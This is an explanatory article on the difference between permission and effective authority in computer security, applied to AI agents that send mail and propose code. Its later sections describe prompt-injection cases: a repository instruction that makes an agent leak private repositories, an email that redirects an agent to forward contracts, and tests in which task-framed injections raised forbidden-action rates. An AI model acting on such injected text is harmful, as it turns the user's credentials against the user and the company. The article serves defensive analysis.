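# Permission and effective authority in AI agents that persuade people and write code

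## What permission and authority mean in computer security

In computer security, a permission is a direct right to perform an operation on something, such as reading a file or sending a message. A program's authority, also called its effective authority, includes every effect it can cause, either through its own permissions or through other programs and people that respond to it. A program with few permissions can therefore have a great deal of authority, and this difference has begun to matter more as companies connect language models to their mail, code and money.

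Suppose a company permits an AI agent to send mail from a company address and to propose changes to the company's code, which a human maintainer has to accept before they take effect. The agent cannot open the payroll files, make payments or run anything on the company's servers. But a clerk with the right to pay suppliers may pay one because the agent asked for it by mail. A maintainer who finds a proposed change reasonable will accept it, and the company's servers will then run the agent's code with their own rights, as will customers who install the next release. The agent breaks no rule and gains no new permission in either case. How much of this would happen depends on the clerk, the maintainer and the build system, and a list of the agent's permissions doesn't cover any of them.

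An AI agent here means a language model (a program that produces text) that is connected to tools and credentials and takes many steps towards a goal a person has set. A tool is an operation, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, that the software around the model carries out when the model calls it. A credential is a password, token or key that a service checks before it acts. Credentials often allow much more than the task requires. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding assistant that its user connects to GitHub, a site that hosts code, with an older kind of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository (project store) that the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one project requires only two of those tools, both read-only,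 in one repository.

The surplus becomes dangerous through prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. Without tools, the same injection would have produced only bad text. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, makes the same point that a manipulated prompt causes wrong actions once a model has tools.

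### Alice, Bob and the password file

Specialists use the definitions that Miller and Shapiro gave in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), a paper meant to explain why researchers doing formal work on access control had declared impossible several things that programmers were already doing. They define permissions as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority is the effects a program may cause, either through its permissions or indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs.

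In this example, Alice and Bob are programs. Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems keep their list of user accounts. Bob does not, and the system blocks him if he tries to open it. But Alice may send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file. This authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to send messages to Bob, and her practice of sending him the text, and he loses it if any of these ends. The system's records include both permissions but not the practice, which is a fact about how Alice behaves.

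Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction between permission and authority from an older one between de jure and de facto transfer of rights, on which the formal methods for calculating authority also build. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later expressed the informal notions in a small formal language. The distinction also appears in everyday systems, many of which let the issuer of a permission mark it as one the holder may not pass on. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such marks mostly push people into workarounds, because the holder can still make requests for someone else and relay the answers, as in Alice's arrangement with Bob.

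Alan Karp, who has worked on capability security for decades, gave a simpler example on the cap-talk mailing list in August 2026. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and shows its contents. The visitor has no permission to read the file, but the server's permission and behaviour together give the visitor authority to see what is in it. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the owner could safely keep secrets there.

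In Karp's example, the server is working as intended, since its purpose is to show the page. In the same thread, he described an object with permission to call a service, which updates a database in response. The caller has authority to make that update but no permission on the database. If the service's behavior changes, the caller's authority changes while its permission stays the same. The agent that sends mail and proposes code is in a similar position. A more trusting clerk or a hurried maintainer changes what the agent can bring about, even though no administrator has changed a setting.

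Conversely, an administrator can change a setting without changing an agent's authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of credentials, and identifies which of them three coding agents could bring about in each of their operating modes. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Build mode for writing code and a Plan mode that restricts its file-editing tool. It can bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes. In Plan mode it still has the shell, a command line through which it can edit files anyway, and it can hand work to helper agents. Gemini CLI removes the shell in its planning mode, which can bring about only 76 outcomes, down from 552. These figures count what each mode makes possible and don't measure how often an agent would do it. They also depend on the list that Chen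 and colleagues chose, though that matters less when comparing two modes of one product.

### Least permission and least authority

The principle of least privilege dates to the 1970s. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft edited by Karp, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues define it as the rule that no person or program should hold more permissions than the work requires. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the principle's originators meant least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous.

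Two Unix commands that do the same work show how the way a program receives its files affects the authority it needs. When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes cp two strings, and cp has to look up the names and open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, the least authority that lets cp do its job includes all of the user's authority to read and write files. When the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes cat two file descriptors, which are handles to those files only. On an ordinary Unix machine, cat also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them. On a system that withheld them, cat would still make the copy and cp would fail.

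The commands differ in how they name a file. A string picks out a file without carrying any right to it, so the right has to come from somewhere else, usually a large standing pool. A file descriptor picks out the file and carries the right together. That makes it close to what security researchers call a capability: an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and conveys the right to use it. (Writers on AI mostly use the word for a model's skill, which is a different matter.)

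An agent with the broad GitHub token is in the same position as cp, because its user names one repository but the token covers them all. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token restricted to reading that repository would have stopped the injected instruction. But they also note that the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the one after that may need another repository. Bucci and colleagues observe that nobody can list in advance the permissions an agent will need, because, unlike conventional software, it works out how to do a job as it goes. Their example is an agent that pays its owner's bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky venture.

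All of this concerns least permission, and an agent that can only send mail and propose code would do fairly well in such a review. Least authority requires looking at what the clerk does when the mail arrives. The two aims can even conflict. An administrator might withdraw an agent's right to run one narrow database query and tell it to mail the database staff when it needs a figure. The agent now has fewer permissions, but the staff can run any query, and a well-argued mail might get the agent more data than the narrow query returned. Whether its authority shrank or grew depends on how careful the staff are.

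### Frames of reference and overt effects

Miller and Shapiro write, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." They use "frame of reference" to mean a boundary between a base system that makes the rules, such as the core of an operating system, and the programs that run on it and can act only as the rules permit. The base system handles only permissions. Moving the boundary can turn what looked like an indirect effect of one program on another into a permission.

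In their example, a program called Cassie is meant to let Q send numbers to Bond without letting anything travel back. Cassie creates one object to which Q can write a number and another from which Bond can read it. In the base system, Q has permission to send messages to the first object and has no connection with Bond. Q still has the authority to get numbers to Bond because of how Cassie's objects behave. Someone who counted those objects as part of the base system would say that Q has permission to send numbers to Bond, but Q can bring about the same things under either description.

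AI agents run on several such layers at once. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish the rules of the harness (the software that runs the model's tools, and that may allow a call, refuse it or ask the user), the operating system's isolation, and the application's own checks. In the slides' example, a program changes students' grades through the interface of Canvas, a teaching platform. The program's request is not a tool call, so the harness's rules do not apply to it, and the operating system cannot check whether a grade is correct. Whether the program "has permission" to change a grade depends on which layer is considered, but the program can change the grade either way.

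Authority stays the same when an analyst redraws the boundary, but it changes whenever someone along the path begins to act differently, as with Karp's database service.

The theory was developed for programs, but Miller and Shapiro extend it to people. They treat a human user, together with the user's shell and files, as in effect another subject, their word for anything that can hold access rights of its own. The clerk can therefore take Alice's place in the analysis, although an analyst can read Alice's code and has much poorer means of knowing what the clerk will do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses routes to catastrophe, also concludes that an assessment has to consider what a system can cause as well as what it is permitted to do, because the system may influence a person who holds the relevant decision rights.

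Miller and Shapiro's definitions cover only overt effects, which travel by means the system's rules provide, such as a message or a call to a service. Covert effects travel through something the designers never intended as a channel. For example, a program that cannot send messages might keep the processor busy to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero, and another program could read the signal by timing its own work. Miller and Shapiro set such channels aside because they were examining models, not implementations. Covert channels matter a good deal for keeping secrets, but they matter less for the agent that writes to the clerk, because it sends an ordinary message that it was allowed to send.

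### "Can do" and "may do"

Even people who know the field confuse permission and authority. In the post that began the August 2026 thread, David Nicol took authority to mean the effects an actor can actually cause, and permission to mean the effects it is allowed to cause under a controlling policy. He later shortened the pair to "can do" and "may do". He found the established terms so easy to mix up that he proposed replacing them with "dry permity" and "wet permity".

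Karp agreed with Nicol about authority but disagreed about permission. For Karp, permission is the ability to invoke something, and authority concerns what the invocation leads to, which depends on how the invoked thing behaves. He wrote that neither is social in any sense of the word that he understood. When Nicol persisted, Karp answered that he was drawing a different distinction from the one between can-do and may-do, and used the web server as an example.

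The disagreement affects what counts as a fault. If permission means what policy allows, any authority beyond permission is a defect, and good design shrinks authority until the two match, which is the goal Nicol set. On Karp's definitions, authority without permission is not always a defect. The visitor who sees the home page does nothing forbidden, and an owner who removed that authority would have no website. The clerk's payment may be what the company wanted or it may be a fraud. It is authority without permission either way, so deciding whether it is acceptable takes a further judgement about what the company intended.

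Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, objected to the new names. He compared the situation to the long period when people confused heat with temperature and so could not form a consistent theory of either. He thought the existing words were fine and the hard part was teaching the distinction. He did not address can-do and may-do by name. But he did say that permission never exceeds authority, which conflicts with Nicol's reading, since a policy can allow what an actor has no means of doing. Matt Rice, another participant, gave the example of a green light on the far side of a river when the drawbridge is up. Such a case cannot arise if a permission is a working right of access, as Miller uses the word, because whoever holds the right can at least cause the effects of using it.

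Even so, the can-do reading is hard to avoid. Chip Morningstar, another member of the list, described its usage as a contrast between "can do" and "allowed to do". Rob Meijer gave the example of a borrowed car, which the borrower has the authority but not the permission to drive into a canal. Miller called the example very nice, although permission there looks a lot like the owner's wishes. In the same thread, Miller conceded that members of the list misstate the distinction among themselves.

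### The other "effective authority"

Papers on AI agents have meanwhile begun to use "effective authority" in a sense that is nearly the opposite of Miller and Shapiro's. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, means by it the authority that current evidence and policy still justify, within a ceiling that the agent's principal has declared. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, whose subject is agents that pass tasks down a chain, write the idea as a formula:

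$$E_i(t) \subseteq D_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the most authority that agent $i$ has legitimately received by delegation, and $E_i(t)$ is the part of it that the agent may exercise at time $t$. If an attacker takes over an agent further up the chain, $E_i(t)$ can shrink while agent $i$'s credentials remain valid. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) similarly sets a fixed ceiling on authority. The active authority beneath that ceiling may shrink freely but may grow only on specified evidence.

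Effective authority of this sort cannot exceed what somebody granted. In Miller and Shapiro's sense it usually does, which is why a separate word is needed. Other definitions fall in between. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the scope of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce, and a permission as a single unit of policy, so authority reads like a large bundle of grants. Parkinson and colleagues come closest to Miller and Shapiro. They define an agent's effective authority as the set of operations it can cause its deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. However, they exclude any channel that the declared deployment leaves out, and it would normally leave out a clerk who reads mail.

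Shajari's main example shows how much the two senses can differ. A trading agent is permitted to place live orders based on assumptions about how calm the market is. When the market breaks down and those assumptions fail, the system restricts the agent to making recommendations, though its model and credentials have not changed. Its effective authority in Shajari's sense has shrunk sharply. But if the human trader who receives the recommendations carries them out without checking, the agent's authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense is about the same as before.

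## Calculating what a program could bring about

To work out what the agent that sends mail and proposes code could bring about, an administrator can start from a list of who holds which permissions. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed methods for calculating what a program could bring about from such a list. Some calculate which permissions the program could acquire, and others calculate which effects it could have without ever holding the permissions for those effects. The methods also differ in how much they assume about the people and programs between the agent and the effect.

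The same company, with a few details added, can be used to compare them. Its agent reads a mailbox, writes to Bob in the finance department (a person this time, not a program), and puts proposed code changes in a queue. Bob reads his inbox, sees the records of the company's account, and can reply to the agent's mailbox and pay invoices from the account. A reviewer reads the queue and can merge a change into the main branch, the version of the code that the company uses. A build server, an automatic program, runs whatever is on the main branch and has permission to update the live servers that customers use.

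### The access matrix and the safety question

Security researchers represent such permissions in an access matrix, which has a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has to the column's object.

| | Agent's mailbox | Bob's inbox | Code queue | Main branch | Account | Live servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | write | write | | | |
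| Bob | write | read | | | read, write | |
| Reviewer | | | read | write | | |
| Build server | | | | read | | write |

Writing to the account means paying from it. The agent has only the three rights in the first row.

A matrix records the rights that exist at one moment, but rights change. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) therefore adds commands that alter the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of steps. The six possible steps are entering a right in a cell, deleting one, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. Users may issue commands in any order, so one starting matrix can change in many ways.

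The safety question is whether a subject could ever obtain a particular right. Formally, a command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it before, and a starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands leaks it. A leak isn't bad in itself, since any useful system lets people share things. If Bob owns the account and owners may share access, the test will find a leak immediately, because Bob could share it himself. Harrison and colleagues advise first deleting from the matrix any subject whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. This accounts for how subjects are expected to behave, but only crudely, because each subject is either removed or assumed to be able to do everything the rules allow.

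Their best-known result is that no algorithm can decide safety for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that have a finite number of states and read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to write commands that imitate any given machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, and a right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol in the cell. One subject also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for these rights, deletes them and enters new ones, creating a subject whenever the machine moves onto unused tape. The right representing the final state leaks exactly when the machine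 reaches that state, so an algorithm that decided safety in every case would also decide which machines reach their final state, which is impossible.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that there is a single set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix. Safety is decidable for some other sets of commands. If each command performs only one step, the shortest route to a leak has a limited length, so a program can try everything up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, traced a flaw in the original analysis of this case to a mistaken assumption about how such systems develop. Harrison and colleagues didn't think the case very realistic, since even a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner takes two steps. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the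 computation probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the paper as proof that the calculation is never possible. In their view, it proves only that some rules make the calculation impossible, and they call it "depressingly easy" to design such rules. They count at least three protection systems for which researchers have proved that safety is decidable. In the invented company, nobody has a command that changes rights, so the table already shows that the agent will never have the right to pay. In a real company, administrators open accounts and grant access, so whether safety is decidable depends on the rules that govern what they do.

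### Take and grant

The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the rules in advance. It draws the permissions as a graph, with a point for every subject and object and an arrow from a subject to whatever it has rights over. The labels on the arrow give the rights, which in the basic version are read, write, take and grant. Objects here are passive, like files, and only subjects can apply the rules:

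- **Take.** If x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds.
- **Grant.** If x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- **Create.** x can make a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove.** x can give up rights that it holds.

Rights can travel against the direction of an arrow if both parties cooperate. Suppose x has only the grant right over y, and y holds a right to a file, which x wants. x cannot take anything from y, but it can create a new object, a box, with take and grant rights over it, and give y the grant right over the box. y then grants the box the right to the file, and x takes that right from the box. x needs both the create rule and y's help to do this.

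Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, give a test for whether a right can reach a given subject. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the rules let subjects create things without limit. It looks for groups of subjects connected by take or grant arrows in either direction, called islands. Any right that one member of an island can obtain, the others can obtain too. A right can also pass between islands across a bridge, which is a path through passive objects whose take and grant arrows form one of a few patterns, such as an unbroken run of take arrows. A right can therefore reach a subject if a chain of islands and bridges leads there from a holder of the right. Spiessens and Van Roy, in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, explain why the test still works with unlimited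 creation: one new subject for each original one is enough for rights to spread as far as they ever could. The remove rule doesn't affect the test, because the rules only check that a right is present.

The company's graph has no take or grant arrows, so each subject is its own island and the agent cannot get the right to pay. If Bob connected the agent to his payment login for convenience, that would add a take arrow from the agent to Bob, and the agent could acquire the right in one step.

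Miller and Shapiro point out that access to data is limited by knowledge, not permission, so anyone who learns or works out a secret key has access to it. If the payment system accepts a password, Bob can email it to the agent. An analyst would then also have to treat Bob's right to write to the mailbox as a grant right and the agent's right to read it as a take right. These two arrows form a bridge between Bob's island and the agent's, and the right to pay could cross it to the agent.

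### Effects without rights

Even when the take-grant test correctly reports that the agent cannot get the right to pay, Bob may be paying every invoice it sends him. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, extended the model to cover the equivalent problem for information. They call a transfer de jure if a user acquires the right to read something and then reads it. It is de facto if the user gets the information, usually with others' help and as a copy, without necessarily acquiring the right. (By "authority" they mean a direct right, which Miller and Shapiro would call permission.)

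Four rules describe how information can reach x from z by way of y. Each adds an arrow labeled "read" from x to z. Bishop and Snyder call this arrow implicit because it shows a possible flow and gives x no right.

| Rule | Arrows already in the graph | Who must be a subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x reads y, z writes to y | x and z | y is a shared mailbox |
| Pass | y reads z, y writes to x | y | y copies from one file to another |
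| Spy | x reads y, y reads z | x and y | x watches what y reads |
| Find | z writes to y, y writes to x | y and z | y forwards what z leaves with it |

The rules apply to implicit arrows as well as real ones, so flows can build on one another. Bishop and Snyder proved that information can travel from one point to another exactly when a certain kind of path connects them. Every read or write along the path needs a subject to perform it, so the path cannot contain two passive objects in a row. A computer can search for such a path in time proportional to the size of the graph, even when users combine these rules with take and grant.

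An implicit arrow gives a weaker guarantee than a right does, because someone who relies on a copy needs whoever made it to have copied accurately, and doesn't see later changes to the original.

To find out what an actor can affect, as opposed to what it can learn, Bishop and Snyder swap "read" and "write" throughout. The mirrored post rule, for example, lets x write to z if x writes to something that z reads. For the company's agent, this gives six steps:

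1. The agent writes to Bob's inbox and Bob reads it, so the agent can write to Bob (post, mirrored).
2. Bob can write to the account, so the agent can write to the account through him (spy, mirrored).
3. The agent writes to the code queue and the reviewer reads it, so the agent can write to the reviewer (post, mirrored).
4. The reviewer can write to the main branch, so the agent can too, through the reviewer (spy, mirrored).
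5. The build server reads the main branch, so the agent can write to the build server (post, mirrored, using the arrow from step 4).
6. The build server can write to the live servers, so the agent can do so through it (spy, mirrored).

The original rules then show what the agent could learn. Bob writes to the agent's mailbox, so the agent can read from Bob. Bob reads the account's records, so the agent can read those too. Further steps add nothing the company would care about.

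Miller and Shapiro call the result an arrangement-only bound on authority, because it is calculated from the arrangement of permissions without knowing how anyone behaves. The agent has three permissions, but the bound includes every payment Bob can make, every change the reviewer can merge, and whatever the build server can do to the live servers. These effects might happen, but no route in the graph can produce an effect outside the bound. The same method gives an arrangement-only bound on permission, which remains three because nothing in the company lets the agent acquire more.

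The two bounds give different results when, for example, an auditor finds a fraudulent payment and asks who had access to the account. The matrix lists only Bob. Miller and Shapiro object on these grounds to an earlier proposal to give security officers a list of everyone permitted to use a compromised object, because such a list omits those who had only indirect access, even if everyone in the system has followed good practice.

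Bishop and Snyder acknowledged that their analysis assumes perfect cooperation, which they thought prudent but perhaps unrealistic. They suggested also counting how many subjects would have to cooperate in a transfer, since more subjects are harder to enlist. In the company, the agent needs one helper to reach the account (Bob) and two to reach the live servers (the reviewer and the build server). Both routes depend on one person's judgement, because the build server automatically runs whatever is on the main branch, yet the count makes the live servers look harder to reach. Counting helpers is useful only if they are about equally hard to enlist.

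### Bounds that use behaviour

Miller and Shapiro object that an arrangement-only bound treats every program as hostile, including those meant to restrict others. Their main example is the caretaker, a pattern from 1974 that lets someone lend access to an object and revoke it later. The lender gives the borrower a small program, the caretaker, that forwards messages to the object until the lender tells it to stop. The caretaker has to hold a reference to the object, so the arrangement-only bound includes the possibility that it gives this reference to the borrower, who would then have permanent access. But anyone who reads the caretaker's few lines of code can see that it never does this.

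Miller and Shapiro call a bound partially behavioural if it takes into account the known behaviour of some of the parties. Such a bound is tighter than one based on the arrangement alone, and it is still reliable if those parties behave as described. Miller and Shapiro recommend using only the arrangement to reason about possible adversaries, and using behaviour to reason about components one has good reason to think one understands. One person may have good reason to think they understand a component that another must treat as a possible adversary, so two parties can analyse the same graph and correctly arrive at different bounds.

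Spiessens and Van Roy similarly distinguish between potential authority, which is everything an entity could cause by fully using its capabilities, and actual authority, which takes the known limits of its behaviour into account. They call the difference authority reduction. The take-grant model handles authority reduction badly because it recognises only two kinds of behaviour, active and passive. A caretaker must be active because it uses its access to the object. But an active subject in the model may do anything its rights allow, so if the borrower gives the caretaker a way to pass rights back, the calculation assumes that the caretaker will do so. Their first improvement described each subject by three features of its interactions: whether it starts them or responds, whether it gives or receives, and whether capabilities or only data change hands. The combinations allow 256 types of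 behaviour, which was still too coarse for many problems they wanted to model.

They then let behaviour depend on what a subject knows. Spiessens, Jaradin and Van Roy (2005), in *SCOLL and SCOLLAR*, present a language for this, SCOLL, and a tool that analyses descriptions written in it. A description has two sorts of rule. Subject rules give the actions that a party might attempt, depending on what it knows, and system rules give the effects of these attempts, including what each party learns and gains access to. Starting from the facts that hold at the beginning, which form a set $X$, the tool applies all the rules at once:

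$$E(X) = X \cup \mathrm{Sys}(X) \cup \bigcup_{s \in S} \mathrm{Subj}_s(X)$$

Here $\mathrm{Sys}(X)$ contains the facts that the system rules add, $\mathrm{Subj}_s(X)$ contains the actions that the rules for subject $s$ add, and $S$ is the set of subjects. The tool applies $E$ repeatedly to its own result until nothing new appears, which always happens if the number of subjects is finite. The final set contains everything that can happen and may also contain things that cannot.

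That guarantee holds only if learning more can add to what a subject does but never take anything away. This condition lets an analyst treat many parties, such as the whole finance department, as one subject and get a bound that may be too loose but is never too tight. If the result is too coarse, the analyst can split the group and repeat the calculation. The calculation places no restrictions on the behavior of subjects about whom nothing is known, so an analyst can bound an AI agent's authority without predicting what it will do, knowing only how the parties around it respond.

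Spiessens and colleagues give the example of two untrusted components, one that needs the screen and one that needs the internet. If the two can cooperate, they can show the user a fake bank page, so the trusted components that deal with both must never introduce them to each other. The tool can report whether a given design prevents this. It can also start from the goal and list ways to restrict a trusted component's behaviour without defeating its purpose. Spiessens later developed the approach in his thesis, *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (2007).

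SCOLL has no separate way of representing data, and Spiessens and colleagues themselves say that the workaround of treating data as a passive subject is insufficient. Two untrusted parties can communicate through a trusted one if the first can influence the trusted party's behaviour and the second can observe that behaviour. Nearly all of the agent's influence in the company works this way, because the agent sends words rather than capabilities.

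Drossopoulou and colleagues formalise Miller's distinctions. They define current and eventual bounds on permission and authority, as well as behavioural and topological ones, and work out how the definitions relate. The names fit Miller and Shapiro's account, which separates what a program can access now from what it might come to access, and treats the arrangement of permissions as the topology of the graph. An administrator who withdraws a right today changes the agent's current permissions, but unless the administrator also checks who could give the right back, the eventual bound may be the same as before.

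### Replacing Bob with a program

Suppose that the company replaces Bob with a program that holds the same rights but pays an invoice only if it matches an order. In the manner of SCOLL, one rule describes what the program can do with an invoice $i$:

$$\mathrm{received}(i) \wedge \mathrm{ordered}(i) \Rightarrow \mathrm{pays}(i)$$

The arrangement-only bound stays the same because the agent can still write to the program, and the program can still write to the account. If the account holds 2 million dollars, the bound covers all of it.

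For the partially behavioural bound, the analyst assumes nothing about the agent, so the agent may send every conceivable invoice, and $\mathrm{received}(i)$ holds for all of them. But $\mathrm{ordered}(i)$ holds only for orders that the company has placed. If the open orders come to 40,000 dollars, the rule yields payments for those orders only. Applying the rule again adds nothing, so the bound on payments falls from 2 million dollars to 40,000. The agent can still influence when the company pays, and perhaps which supplier it pays first.

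The figure depends on several details of the program. If the program takes the supplier's bank details from the invoice instead of the company's own records, the agent can decide who receives the 40,000 dollars. If it doesn't check whether it has already paid an order, the agent can send the same invoice repeatedly. The calculation would not reveal this second fault, because a fact in SCOLL either holds or does not, so the result shows which invoices the program might pay but not how often. An ordinary SCOLL rule also cannot express "pay once", because it cannot make the program do less after learning that an order has been paid.

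By step 6, the agent can write to the live servers. If the list of orders is stored there, the agent might add an order, so $\mathrm{ordered}(i)$ could hold for any invoice and the bound returns to 2 million dollars. The same happens if the payment program's code is in the repository, because a merged change could remove the check. The company can rely on the lower figure only if the agent cannot change the orders or the program. It could also replace the reviewer with a program that merges only certain kinds of change, though a rule for acceptable software changes is much harder to write than one for acceptable invoices.

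### People and devices

None of this works for Bob, because a person has no code to inspect. If the company has a policy that Bob pays only invoices that match an order, an analyst could write that policy into the model as his subject rule. But a subject rule has to cover everything the subject might do, including payments Bob makes when he is tired or when somebody has convinced him that the case is urgent. A bound based on the policy holds only if Bob never breaks it. The company could usefully study how often Bob pays invoices he shouldn't, but that rate wouldn't give a bound, because a model of what can happen has to include bad payments even if only one in a thousand is bad. The reliable course is to assume that Bob may do anything he is permitted to do, which brings back the arrangement-only bound with all 2 million dollars in it.

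The graph also leaves out the external world. Miller and Shapiro divide the world into a computational system, which holds every object of interest, and an external world. Programs and the external world can affect each other only through devices on the boundary, which are connected to the external world "by unexplained means". Inside the boundary, access can come only from earlier access, so two unconnected parts of the graph stay unconnected. This guarantee doesn't cover connections that run through the external world.

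Suppose the company withdraws the agent's right to write to Bob's inbox. The graph then has no path from the agent to the account. But the reviewer has lunch with Bob, and might mention a remark about an angry supplier that the agent included in a proposed code change. An analyst could add the lunch table to the graph as an object that all employees read and write. The graph would then have a path to the account from the agent again, and also from anyone else who can write to any employee.

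The agent's mailbox is also a device, and it receives mail from people who are not in the matrix. If the analyst adds a stranger with the right to write to that mailbox, the mirrored post rule adds an arrow from the stranger to the agent. The stranger's arrangement-only bound then includes everything the six steps gave the agent.

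## The confused deputy, from a 1988 compiler to language-model agents

The stranger who can write to the agent's mailbox has no rights in the company, and can reach the account or the live servers only if the agent acts on the mail, using its own rights for the stranger's purposes. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone induces it to use rights that the person lacks. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts the incident that convinced him that operating systems need capabilities.

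### The compiler and the billing file

The incident happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler gave it their access rights and could name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory, including the billing file, BILL.

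One customer learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open the file for writing, and the operating system opened it because the compiler had the license. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing information with its debugging output.

The operating system's check worked as designed, because the compiler had the right to write to BILL. The customer lacked that right, but the system did not check the customer's rights separately. *Capabilities* (2023), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, describes the customer as having authority to write to BILL without having permission.

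Hardy goes through checks that a programmer might add to the compiler. It could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL specifically, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the license, though the code itself had not changed.

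Hardy traces the fault to the compiler, which had rights from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using. Its programmers intended it to use the license for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, and the operating system granted the request if either source allowed it. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of rights, so that a request to open BILL with the customer's rights would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sets, and programs also held rights over things other than files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the repair.

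With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The compiler would use the first to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A customer who knows the name BILL but isn't allowed to write to that file would have no capability for it to hand over. In the earlier example, `cat` receives its files this way, while `cp` receives file names, as Tymshare's compiler did.

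In a March 2026 thread on the cap-talk list, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Alan Karp defined a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Mark Miller had started the thread by posting a chatbot's explanation of the problem, which recommended least privilege and careful checking of inputs. Karp objected that least privilege solves other problems, and that such advice assumes the deputy has a bug. He added that a deputy often cannot check the requester's rights, because just knowing them might break a policy or a privacy law.

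Hardy's case supports Karp on least privilege. If the license had covered only STAT, the one file in SYSX that the compiler needed, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics by naming STAT. Hardy warns about this in an aside to readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities.

### From a file name to a purpose

An agent that reads its user's mail has the user's credentials and takes in text from anyone who writes to the user. When it calls a tool, the service behind the tool finds the credentials valid. The call carries no record of whether the user's request or a stranger's text led to it, just as the compiler's request carried no record of whose rights it relied on.

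Some injections match Hardy's case almost exactly. For example, a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice, but that invoice is fraudulent and contains the fraudster's account number. The agent makes a payment, as its user wanted, but to an account that the fraudster designated.

Hardy's customer supplied a file name that changed where the compiler wrote its debugging output, but the compiler still did what its code specified. Some injections go further and give an agent a new task. For example, an email can tell the agent to collect last month's contracts and forward them to an outside address, and the model then picks the tools and fills in the arguments. An agent can also write such text itself, for other agents to read.

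Capabilities alone do not solve this problem. Suppose every right the agent holds is a capability, with one for the contracts and one for sending mail. The stranger cannot forge either one or hand over a capability they lack. But the agent holds both while it reads the stranger's mail, and the model then chooses what to do with them. Capabilities worked for the compiler because its code always used the customer's capability for the customer's output. A model has no such fixed code, and the mail can change its choice.

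Unlike Hardy's customer, the stranger also has no rights to lend. If the software around the model could determine that a particular mail had prompted an action, it could apply the sender's rights and refuse the action. But the user's request and the stranger's mail both reach the model as text, and the resulting call doesn't show which of them prompted it.

Injections often work better when they present the stranger's request as part of the user's task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests comparing a crude injected command with one that asked for the same action as a necessary step in that task. The share of trials in which the model attempted the forbidden action rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. But Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, attempted the action less often with the second framing when the text was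 in Spanish.

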